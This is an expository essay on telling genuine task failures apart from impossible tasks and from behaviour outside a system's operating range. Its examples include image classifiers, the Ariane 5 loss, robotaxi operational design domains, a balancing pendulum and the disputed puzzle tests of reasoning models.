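# Telling task failures from behaviour outside a system's operating range

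## Four reasons a system's output can be wrong

An eight-digit pocket calculator does arithmetic on numbers that fit its display. If someone keys in 12,345 × 678 and the display shows anything other than 8,369,910, the calculator has failed. The exact square of 99,999,999 is 9,999,999,800,000,001, which has sixteen digits, so failing to display it is not an arithmetical error. And if the calculator is in a hot oven, whatever it displays is poor evidence of how well it multiplies.

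Anyone who judges a system by its outputs has to sort cases like these, whether the system is a machine, an animal or a computer program that learned from examples. A wrong or strange output may mean that the system failed at something it can do. It may also mean that the system met a situation in which there was nothing it could meaningfully attempt. From the outside the two often look alike, and it helps to separate four possible reasons:

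- The system failed a bona fide task. A task is bona fide when the system's inputs, outputs and resources are enough for it and the conditions are ones the system is meant for, so that a wrong result counts as a failure. A botched 12,345 × 678 is the plain example.
- The task could not be done. No calculator with eight digits, however well made, can display a sixteen-digit number in full.
- The system was doing something else. Suppose the user's finger slips from × to + and the display shows 13,023. That is wrong as a product and exactly right as a sum. An attempt at a task is behaviour best explained as directed at that task, whether or not it succeeds, and the calculator never attempted the multiplication.
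- The conditions lay outside the system's operating range, which is the set of conditions in which its makers built or trained it to work or, for an organism, in which natural selection shaped it to work. Engineers also say "operating envelope". An oven is outside it.

A task is usually broader than any one test of it. Squaring is a task, and squaring 99,999,999 is one instance of it. The eight-digit calculator can show the exact square of every whole number up to 9,999 and of none above it, so only some instances of squaring are fair tests of the calculator. The heat of the oven is a background condition. Background conditions are everything about a test apart from the system and the question, such as the temperature, the lighting, the time limit or, for a program that answers written questions, the format of the prompt.

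These reasons can overlap. A calculator in an oven that gets the keystrokes for the square of 99,999,999 is outside its operating conditions and has also been given a task it can't do. It therefore helps to make the checks in order, starting with the conditions the system is built for. Those conditions determine which display, time limit and resources count, and without them there is no definite answer to whether the task is possible. The same chip with a longer display, for example, might manage the square. It is worth asking whether the system attempted the task only if the task is possible. A verdict of failure comes last because it requires ruling out the other explanations.

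A system outside its range can still give correct answers. A calculator on a hot car dashboard will probably still multiply correctly. An impossible task doesn't force a wrong answer either, because a system can abstain, which means declining to answer or indicating that the question cannot be answered. As a simple example, many calculators show an error sign when a calculation overflows.

### Brightened cats and aeroplanes

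A calculator's designers can say what each part of it does. Developers of machine-learning systems lack that advantage, because nobody writes the rules down. For example, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". To build this one, developers collect thousands of photographs, label each one, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly agree with theirs. The labelled photographs are the training data.

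The training photographs come from a larger pool of possible photographs. Many in that pool show tabbies and spaniels, most are in focus and taken in daylight, and hardly any are taken from directly overhead. A distribution describes this mix mathematically by giving the probability of each possible input. A new photograph is in distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out of distribution otherwise. The formal definitions are more careful, but the idea is the same.

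In a covariate shift, the measured features of the input (the "covariates") change in kind, but the correct answers stay valid. For example, a photograph of a cat brightened until the fur is nearly white may look like nothing in the training data, but "cat" is still the right answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.

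If the same classifier is shown an aeroplane, both of the labels it can give are wrong. This is a semantic shift, in which inputs of a new class appear and the system has no correct answer available. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) says of such cases that "the model has no hope of reaching a correct label." The aeroplane is therefore the same kind of case as the square of 99,999,999. If the classifier labels the brightened cat "dog", however, a correct label was available, and whether the error counts as a failure depends on whether the classifier's makers meant it to handle overexposed photographs.

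A classifier can be right about an out-of-distribution input and wrong about an in-distribution one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show both cases in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They took a classifier for ten kinds of image and brightened its test pictures in steps. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but the classifier still labelled one of the cat pictures shown in the paper correctly at every step. It also mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, which are as clearly in distribution as an input can be.

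Guérin and colleagues use a separate term, model scope, for the set of inputs on which a given model is correct. It included the brightened cat but not those 127 images. The term matters most for the design of monitors, components that decide whether to accept or reject a model's output while the model runs. A monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar would throw away the correct label on that cat and might well let the 127 errors through.

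The model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether an input is familiar. As Li and colleagues point out, a cat-or-dog classifier has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane has one of those features, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog, even though to a person it looks nothing like either.

Writers use "out of distribution" in different senses. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, includes both covariate and semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, includes only new classes and treats a covariate-shifted image as in distribution, on the grounds that the classifier ought to be able to handle it. The wider sense seems closer to the literal meaning, since the brightened cat did not come from the training distribution either. But it leaves open whether a right answer was available, which is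 often what someone judging a wrong output most wants to know.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unsuitable conditions

People often confuse "out of distribution" with "outside the operating range". Whether an input is out of distribution depends on the training data, while a machine's operating range depends on what somebody built it to do. For cars, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the distribution of pixels that reach a camera from a domain that people describe in terms of weather, road features and traffic. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) likewise treats "in-domain" and "in-distribution" as two conditions that an input to a learned component has to meet.

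Hodge and colleagues imagine a traffic sign detector for self-driving cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operating range, so a mistake there does not count as a failure. A rare European sign is inside the range, but the detector may not recognise it because too few training images included it. The detector may also miss a European sign because of the way its developers set up the training. Both of the European cases are failures, but the first calls for more photographs and the second for a better training run.

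Night images are out of distribution for the car's camera, which was trained on daytime images, regardless of what anyone intended. If the makers specified daytime use only, the car is also outside its operating range after dark. If they promised that it would work at night, it is inside its operating range and its errors are failures.

One might still expect training data, at least, to fall inside the range. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found otherwise when they built a system to spot the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They specified clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within set limits of position and tilt. Then they compared an existing training set of 12,212 synthetic images with the limits on position and tilt alone. Only 7,868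 of them, about 64%, passed. A model trained on the whole set would have found the other third perfectly familiar, and every one of those images would have been in distribution and outside the operating range at once. (Dario and colleagues removed them before training.)

Hodge and colleagues describe out-of-distribution detection as the means of recognising when a system leaves its intended domain. This may help as a rough check, since unsuitable conditions often produce unfamiliar inputs, but the runway images suggest it is not enough on its own. A detector trained to treat all 12,212 images as normal would have had no basis for flagging a badly placed aircraft.

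*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) presents an older scheme that makes some of the same distinctions. It traces unreliable outputs to three sources: the limits of the model itself, poor input data such as a blurred image, and use outside the intended scope, as when a model tested on German traffic signs is used on American roads. The scheme has no separate category for a task that could not be done or for a system that was doing something else. Omitting the second matters little for a component that labels every picture it receives, but it is a serious gap for language models, programs that produce text and can respond to a question in any way that text allows.

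### A dispute about puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning models", language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. Past a certain size, accuracy collapsed. Many readers took this as proof that the models could not really reason. Those who replied to the paper found several of the four reasons mixed together in its results.

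One puzzle, River Crossing, requires pairs of people to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The test included such cases and scored every one as a failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable instances. It reliably solved instances with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The hardest instances for it were small ones, with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

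The other disputed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and fifteen need 32,767. Lawsen cited a replication in which a model stopped listing moves, saying it did so "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, most got it right, though the number of trials was small. On this reading, the models had been giving the pattern instead of listing every move.

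Output limits seem to explain only some of the failures. By Lawsen's own estimate, a complete answer would have fitted within those limits up to twelve or thirteen disks, but most of the models failed before nine, so lack of room cannot explain the collapse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then mostly removed the length constraint by asking the model for a few moves at a time. Success still fell as disks were added, with clear difficulty from about eight. Those look like real failures, at least for that model in 2025.

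The river-crossing puzzles that had no solution should not have been scored. Some of the incomplete Tower of Hanoi answers were probably not attempts to list every move, and some Tower of Hanoi answers were simply wrong. A single accuracy curve combined all three cases.

### What hangs on the verdict

Knowing why an output is wrong matters most in practice because it determines what to repair. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, drawn from real software projects, that developers of language models used for a year and a half to measure progress. Each problem comes with hidden tests that a correct repair should pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious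 flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests insisted on details that the problem never mentioned. One imported a function by a particular name, so a working repair that used a different name would fail. Because the audit covered only problems the model had trouble with, the rate for all 500 may well be lower, but roughly 80 problems were still seriously flawed. Training the model further would not fix those flaws. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

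The verdict also affects which abilities we credit to a system, so successes need as much suspicion as failures. A later OpenAI model solved 31 of the problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed prior knowledge of that setting from the software's published history, so it passed partly because it had already been exposed to the material. In River Crossing, by contrast, the test hid an ability that was there, which psychologists would describe as poor performance concealing competence.

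For someone deciding whether to deploy a system, the conditions in which it makes errors can matter more than the number of errors. If a runway detector specified for clear weather fails only in fog, an airline might still use it, provided that something dependable switches it off in fog. If it misses runways on clear days, restricting its use by weather will not solve the problem.

Whether a wrong output is a task failure or a result of running the system outside its operating range affects what it shows about the mechanism. If a calculator at room temperature gives every product ten times too large, the error is a good clue to how it multiplies, and an engineer would first check how it places the decimal point. Stray digits on a calculator in an oven are mainly a clue to how heat affects electronics. An engineer who took them for a clue to the multiplication routine could spend a long time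 looking for a fault that isn't there.

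## Setting out the conditions a system is built for

Calling a wrong output a failure requires some idea of the conditions in which the system should work. There are four common ways to specify those conditions, and each has its own weakness.

The most direct way to establish the conditions a system is built for is to read the designer's specification. If a calculator's manual gives a range of 0 to 40 °C, an error at 60 °C is clearly outside it. The specification is written before the error occurs, so nobody can adjust it to fit the result. But it covers only the conditions its writers thought of, and makers have some interest in writing it narrowly, since it's harder to blame them for failures under conditions they excluded. Some systems have no usable specification. Dario and colleagues point out that developers often turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating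 conditions.

When a system has no written specification, the natural place to look for its operating range is its history. Natural selection shaped moths over millions of years of nights without electric light, so a moth circling a lamp is outside its range. For a learned system, the counterpart is the training data, which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) uses to define operating conditions. History is at least a matter of fact, but it includes cases that are there by accident. For example, a range inferred from the runway pictures that Dario and colleagues examined would have included the third of them that broke the specified limits on position and tilt.

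Another way is to measure performance and draw the boundary where it becomes too poor. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did something like this in November 2026, when it barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Measurement can reveal limits that nobody wrote down, but it easily becomes circular. If the range is defined as wherever the system works, the system can never fail inside it. The three cars failed on a freeway where Waymo was still operating, and the later ban doesn't excuse their errors.

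Finally, one can set the conditions according to the user's purpose. A thermometer that reads nothing below 35 °C is no use to a doctor treating hypothermia, regardless of the range stated in its manual. This approach focuses on whether the system suits the job, which is usually the reason for judging it. But an eight-digit calculator isn't defective just because a buyer wants sixteen digits, and two users with different purposes could reach opposite verdicts on the same output.

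The four usually agree closely enough that nobody notices which one they are using, but they differed for a component of the Ariane 5 rocket.

### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5, a European rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of roughly 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had reused from its predecessor, Ariane 4.

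Two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let the crew restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so the two rockets would have software in common.

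The alignment routine calculated a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On an Ariane 4 trajectory, the quantity stayed below that limit. On Ariane 5, horizontal velocity builds up five times faster, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the number became too large. The conversion raised an error, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The standby unit had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then received a diagnostic pattern from the active unit, treated it as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces broke it up.

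That trajectory was plainly inside the inertial unit's range if the range is defined by the user's purpose, since the unit was there to guide Ariane 5, but outside it if the range is defined by past use, because the software had flown only on Ariane 4. Nobody could settle the question from measured performance, because the units had passed rigorous environmental tests, some of them harsher than Ariane 5 required, but had never been run through a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory. The specification stated no operating limits, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the trajectory data out of it.

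Whether this was a task failure depends on which part of the system is considered. The conversion instruction received a number too large for 16 bits, as in the case of the calculator's sixteen-digit square. The alignment routine was designed for a stationary rocket, so it ran outside its range after every lift-off, including those on Ariane 4, where this did no harm. The unit's supplier, in the Board's words, "was only following the specification given to it". The rocket as a whole, however, was flying its planned course in acceptable weather, so its loss was clearly a failure.

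I would not excuse the unit's design entirely, and neither did the Board. Both units' hardware was working, and although one calculation had become impossible, they could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, which would still have allowed it to be guided. The Board attributed the instruction to shut down to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. A backup is a sensible remedy for those faults, but it doesn't help with a software error that both units share.

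Most of the responsibility for the loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501 seems to lie with the people who set the requirements. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data. Partners at several contractual levels had shared in the decision. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the loss as a case study in system engineering, which seems to be the right level at which to place it.

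The Board also concluded that a declaration of operating limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. Makers of automated vehicles now use a similar declaration.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a driving system's makers specifically designed it to function. It is an operating range fixed by specification. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists what a manufacturer has to describe:

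- geographic limits
- the type and condition of the roads, and their speed limits
- weather and lighting
- other road users and the traffic around the vehicle

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard, adds connectivity and allows entries that apply only under certain conditions. For instance, a maker could include motorways only when they are dry.

An operational design domain (ODD) is defined more by conditions than by places. Under draft guidance to the UN rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer might enter a new area without changing the ODD if the area falls within the ODD's existing bounds. If the new area has different traffic laws, the manufacturer has to amend its safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

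To detect that it is leaving the domain, a vehicle needs each condition in a form it can check while driving. Engineers commonly represent the ODD as a multidimensional space, with speed along one axis, for example, and rainfall along another. A monitor compares the current values with their limits, and the vehicle is inside the ODD as long as every value is within bounds. Speed, position and time of day are easy to check. A flooded street or a construction closure is much harder, because the vehicle has to recognise it first, possibly with the same cameras and software whose reliability is in question.

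*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) sets out two options for a vehicle that reaches the limit of the conditions it is built for. It can hand over to a person who is ready to drive, or it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which the engineering body SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3 on SAE's scale of automation, a person in the driver's seat has to be available to take over. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping on motorways, for example, gives that person ten seconds to respond. A level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, has to be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help.

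Some stops are better than others, and *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different kinds of damage. A car that has lost one camera might still reach a car park, while a car with failing brakes may have to stop much sooner.

A vehicle in conditions its makers excluded still has one task, which is to stop safely. Failing to do so is a task failure. Other bad driving in those conditions is not, although someone may still be held responsible for the harm.

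### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began to stop at intersections and in traffic lanes.

Reports of the scale differ. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, and that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the count covers stoppages of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stoppages as cars. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals and an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes.

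Dark signals were inside the cars' operating range during the 20 December blackout, both by specification and by measured performance. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars also sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. During the blackout, these requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, as of March, there were 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country.

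So this looks like a failure within the domain, though of the whole service more than of any one car. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, similarly told Fortune (2025) that it was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars. I think that is mostly right, but the cars' design did contribute. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests during its early deployment and, by its own account, was only now adapting them to its current scale. As on Ariane 5, a feature stayed in use after the conditions it was designed for had changed, and nobody seems to have examined the limit that mattered, which here was how many cars could ask for help at once.

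A defender of the company could say that a citywide blackout is a different condition from one dark signal, or even 7,000 of them. There was gridlock, police were directing traffic by hand, and the city was advising residents to stay at home. If so, the cars had left their domain and had to reach a minimal risk condition, but many of them stood in the road. Whether that counts is unclear, because a car standing in an intersection is certainly stopped and arguably stable. For this reason, Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants SAE to add a minimum requirement to the definition. In his view, a vehicle that merely pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

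The cars failed either at driving inside the domain or at leaving it properly. Waymo's description of its system supports the first explanation more strongly.

The storm of 18 November 2026 is a better candidate for an exit from the operating range. Several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company had followed the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), and it paused service at around 11 a.m. Withdrawing is the right response to conditions outside the range, but Waymo paused too late for the cars that were already stuck.

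### Do learned systems have an edge at all?

Everything so far assumes that a range has a boundary, but one might object that learned systems don't have one. As Guérin and colleagues brightened their test images, their classifier's accuracy fell gradually, with no obvious cutoff. Even on the brightest images, accuracy stayed well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the classifier was still extracting something useful. It also mislabelled some of its training images, so its errors were not confined to the edge of the range.

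The system's surroundings are also hard to bound. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, describe public roads as an "open context", an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* likewise treats every ODD as an approximation of the real conditions.

Errors well inside the range are easier to account for, because setting a range doesn't guarantee that the system will make no errors within it. The rare European traffic sign that a detector misses was one example. Hodge and colleagues expect such gaps in general, because a learned model only approximates its ODD. Shrinking the range to exclude the gaps would leave only the model scope, and no error could then count as a failure.

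The gradual decline is a stronger objection, but mainly to the idea that measurement alone can locate the edge of the operating range. People also have to choose the accuracy they require. If the classifier's makers require 90%, only the original pictures are inside the range. If they require 75%, the first step of brightening is inside too, because accuracy there was 80.4%. If they require 50%, the range also includes the second step, where accuracy was 55.2%. The same mislabelled cat can therefore be a task failure under one requirement and outside the range under another.

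Regulators often choose where a system's operating range ends. The UN regulation on lane keeping at first allowed automated driving only up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The amendment took effect without any change to the cars. The limit was precise because people had agreed on it, and they could change it for the same reason.

A specification can set exact limits on operating conditions while the vehicle adjusts its behaviour gradually as conditions change. German drivers learn to keep a following distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h, and they leave more room when it rains. Fraunhofer's *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* examines whether automated vehicles can adapt similarly, and warns that adapting may not always be possible or sufficient. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to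 Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) draws on recent research to argue that engineers should not classify a vehicle's behaviour after a fault as just "operational" or "non-operational". A vehicle may be able to continue in a limited way after some faults, but only to stop after others.

I think the objection holds close to the boundary. An error at 129 km/h and an error at 131 km/h probably have the same cause, even though only one counts as a failure under the rules. Anyone studying the mechanism should record the speed and the error rate at nearby speeds, and put little weight on which side of the boundary the error fell.

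### What range does a language model have?

A carmaker can at least list the roads and weather a car is built for. It is much less clear what a comparable list would contain for a general-purpose language model, which people use for anything from translation to tax questions.

Developers publish some limits. One is the context window, a hard limit on how much text a model can process at once. Some also name supported languages. In its model card for Llama 3.1 (2024), Meta listed eight and deliberately placed use in any other language out of scope, although the training data had included more.

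Usage policies mostly serve a different purpose from a declared range, though they look similar. They forbid uses that could cause harm, whether or not the model is good at them. A policy will prohibit fraudulent emails, for example, even if the model writes them well. Permitting a use also doesn't imply that the model is competent at it. Developers' documents seldom state anything as specific as how many digits a model should be able to add or how many disks it should manage in the Tower of Hanoi.

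The EU's AI Act comes closer to an ODD with its concept of "intended purpose", which it defines as the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The definition covers what the provider says in sales material as well as in instructions and technical documents, which makes it harder to advertise a broad use while specifying a narrow one. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the instructions must also state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

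The concept is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because the Act defines them by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their providers have to document the model's intended tasks and the kinds of system others can build it into, but this description can be very broad. The range usually narrows when somebody turns the model into a product. For example, a company that builds a tool for screening job applicants will normally be the provider of a high-risk system, and then has to state what the tool is for and how accurate it should be.

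Someone testing the bare model has no such statement to rely on. If the model gets a forty-digit addition wrong, no published document is likely to settle whether it should have got the answer right. The tester can still declare a range for the test, such as additions of up to twenty digits, posed in English, with room for written working. The tester should do this before seeing the answers, since a range chosen afterwards could be drawn to exclude any wrong answer.

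## Checking that the task could be done

Once the tester has set the conditions, the next check is whether success was possible in them at all. If no system with the same inputs, outputs and resources could have given a right answer, a wrong one is no evidence of poor work. A possible task has to meet four requirements:

- A correct answer exists. A timetabling program cannot fit five one-hour exams into a single room that is open for four hours, because no such timetable exists.
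- The answer is among the outputs the system can give. A kitchen scale that displays whole grams cannot report 2.5 grams, just as a cat-or-dog classifier has no label for an aeroplane.
- The inputs carry the information needed. A machine that sorts parcels only by weight cannot separate a kilogram of salt from a kilogram of sugar.
- Time, memory and output length are sufficient. A satellite with ten minutes of radio contact cannot send pictures that take an hour to transmit.

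A system's inputs, outputs and resources all depend on what counts as part of the system. A language model cannot run a program on its own, for example, but it can with access to a computer. A task that is impossible for the model alone may then be easy for the model with a computer, so testers have to say which of the two they are testing.

One success is enough to show that a task can be done. Showing that it is impossible takes a proof or a search through every option, because even a thousand failures may only mean that the task is hard.

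### Two situations that look the same

There is a short general proof for missing information. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows that if a system cannot tell two situations apart, and no single response is correct in both, it must fail in at least one of them. The system's response depends on the situation only through what it registers, and it registers the same thing in both, so it responds the same way in both. If the parcel sorter has one bin for salt and another for sugar, it puts all the one-kilogram parcels in the same bin, so it missorts either the salt or the sugar.

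Letting the sorter toss a coin doesn't get around this. Mahran treats the result of the toss as part of the input, and for any given result the sorter still handles salt and sugar alike. Its success rates on the two therefore add up to at most 100%. It could get half of each right, or all of the salt and none of the sugar. Memory does help, so the proof assumes that nothing carries over from one case to the next. If salt and sugar always alternated, a sorter that remembered its last parcel could separate them.

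The proof doesn't show which of the two situations will go wrong, so the tester needs to try both. A sorter that puts every kilogram parcel in the salt bin is right about all the salt, but this is no evidence that it can recognise salt, and someone who tested it only on salt would never discover the problem.

The proof applies both when the inputs are identical and when the system loses the difference while processing them, but the two cases should be judged differently. If two photographs reach a classifier as the same pixels, no classifier could separate them. If the pixels differ and the trained network discards the difference, a better network with the same camera might have kept it, so the task was possible and the error is a failure. The check should therefore consider what information reached the system, not how much of it the system used.

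### A pendulum that no controller could save

Limits on output are harder to judge when a system acts over time, because success depends on a whole sequence of outputs. As an example, take a light rod with a weight at the top, balanced on a motorised pivot. Let θ be its lean from vertical in radians, θ' the speed at which the lean changes, and θ'' the acceleration. For small leans,

θ'' = ω²θ + u

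The term ω²θ is the effect of gravity. It grows as the rod leans further, and ω is larger for shorter rods. The term u is the acceleration from the motor, which can push in either direction up to a strength U.

Whether the rod can recover depends on its lean and its speed together, and one number combines them: z = θ + θ'/ω. To find how z changes, differentiate it and substitute the equation of motion:

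z' = θ' + θ''/ω = θ' + ωθ + u/ω = ωz + u/ω

Suppose z is positive. The best the motor can do is push back at full strength, which gives z' = ωz − U/ω. If z is U/ω² or more, this is zero or positive, so z cannot shrink. But a rod at rest and upright has z = 0, so it can never get back there. The same argument works in mirror image when z is negative. Recovery is therefore possible only if

|θ + θ'/ω| < U/ω²

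Within that bound, recovery is always possible in this model. A full push brings z down to zero, and the motor can then switch off. When z = 0, θ' = −ωθ, so the rod moves towards the vertical at just the speed needed to settle there.

Let ω = 3 per second, which corresponds to a rod about 1.1 metres long, and U = 0.9 radians per second squared. The bound is then 0.9/9 = 0.1. Suppose the rod starts with a lean of 0.05 radians, just under 3°, and is moving away from vertical at 0.12 radians per second. Then z = 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, which is inside the bound. A full push would bring z to zero in about 0.77 seconds, so if the rod falls, the controller has failed. If the rod starts at the same lean but moves at 0.21 radians per second, z = 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12, and no controller could recover. Even with the motor at full strength from the first instant, z passes 0.5 within about a second. Preventing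 that fall would require a stronger motor.

In the recoverable case, the controller has about 35 milliseconds to act before z grows from 0.09 to 0.1. It needs a second reading of the lean within that time to determine how the rod is moving. A single reading cannot distinguish a rod moving outwards at 0.12 from one moving inwards at 0.42, for which z is −0.09, and the two soon need pushes in opposite directions. If the sensor is too slow to provide the second reading in time, the task is impossible for that controller with that sensor, even though the motor is strong enough.

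### River crossings with no solution

The disputed puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* raise the same question for language models. In River Crossing, each pair is an actor and their agent. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too, and the boat can't cross empty. The Apple researchers used a boat that held two people for two or three pairs, and one that held three for more pairs. They collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

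The puzzle can be solved for up to three pairs if the boat holds two people, and for up to five pairs if it holds three. A check beforehand would have exposed the impossible instances with little computation. With six pairs, each of the twelve people and the boat can be on either bank, which makes 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements. An ordinary computer can search all of them almost instantly.

With a boat for four, any number of pairs can cross. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. Every actor always stays with their own agent, so nobody can break the rule. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings this way. The success that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reported with 100 pairs therefore shows that the model could continue a long pattern without error, but it is weak evidence of planning.

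The comment that made the impossible instances widely known has an odd history. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, describes it as a joke paper by a non-researcher and quotes the author's later explanation that it was "obvious satire". Lawsen credits Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, with most of the writing. The comment also contained errors:

- Its first version assumed that models had to write out the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning. This put the largest Tower of Hanoi that would fit at six or seven disks, suspiciously close to where the models failed and about half the corrected figure. (A human reader of the draft had suggested the assumption.)
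- It stated five tokens per move, while its formulas used ten. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.
- It asserts that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but quotes no answer in which a model did so.

None of this affects the objection to River Crossing, which holds whoever makes it and however seriously they meant it.

In a later version of the paper, the Apple researchers dropped the instances with six or more pairs, which have no solution, calling them "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". They replied that their main finding stands because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where eleven crossings are enough.

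This reply is good because the three-pair puzzle was a fair test. It has a solution, the prompt gives all the rules, and the answer fits in a few lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models, still made its first illegal move as early as the fourth crossing, although it almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. The models were therefore already failing on a solvable puzzle, and the unsolvable instances only made the collapse look more complete than the evidence allowed.

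Not all models showed this collapse, though. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran each solvable configuration ten times with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had little trouble with the puzzles that used a boat for two. Their discussion also mistakenly describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having many solutions, though by the rule given earlier in the paper they have none.

### Room for the moves

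The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, so the dispute was about the fourth requirement, that the model has enough room to write the solution down. The Apple researchers allowed most of their models 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, a solution for thirteen disks takes about 82,000 tokens, so these models could not write out every move for thirteen or more disks. The later version of the paper leaves those cases out.

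The collapse came at about eight disks, where a solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. The position of the errors is further evidence that a shortage of tokens was not the cause. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that ran out of tokens, or stopped early to save them, would leave an incomplete but correct list, not one with an illegal move near the beginning.

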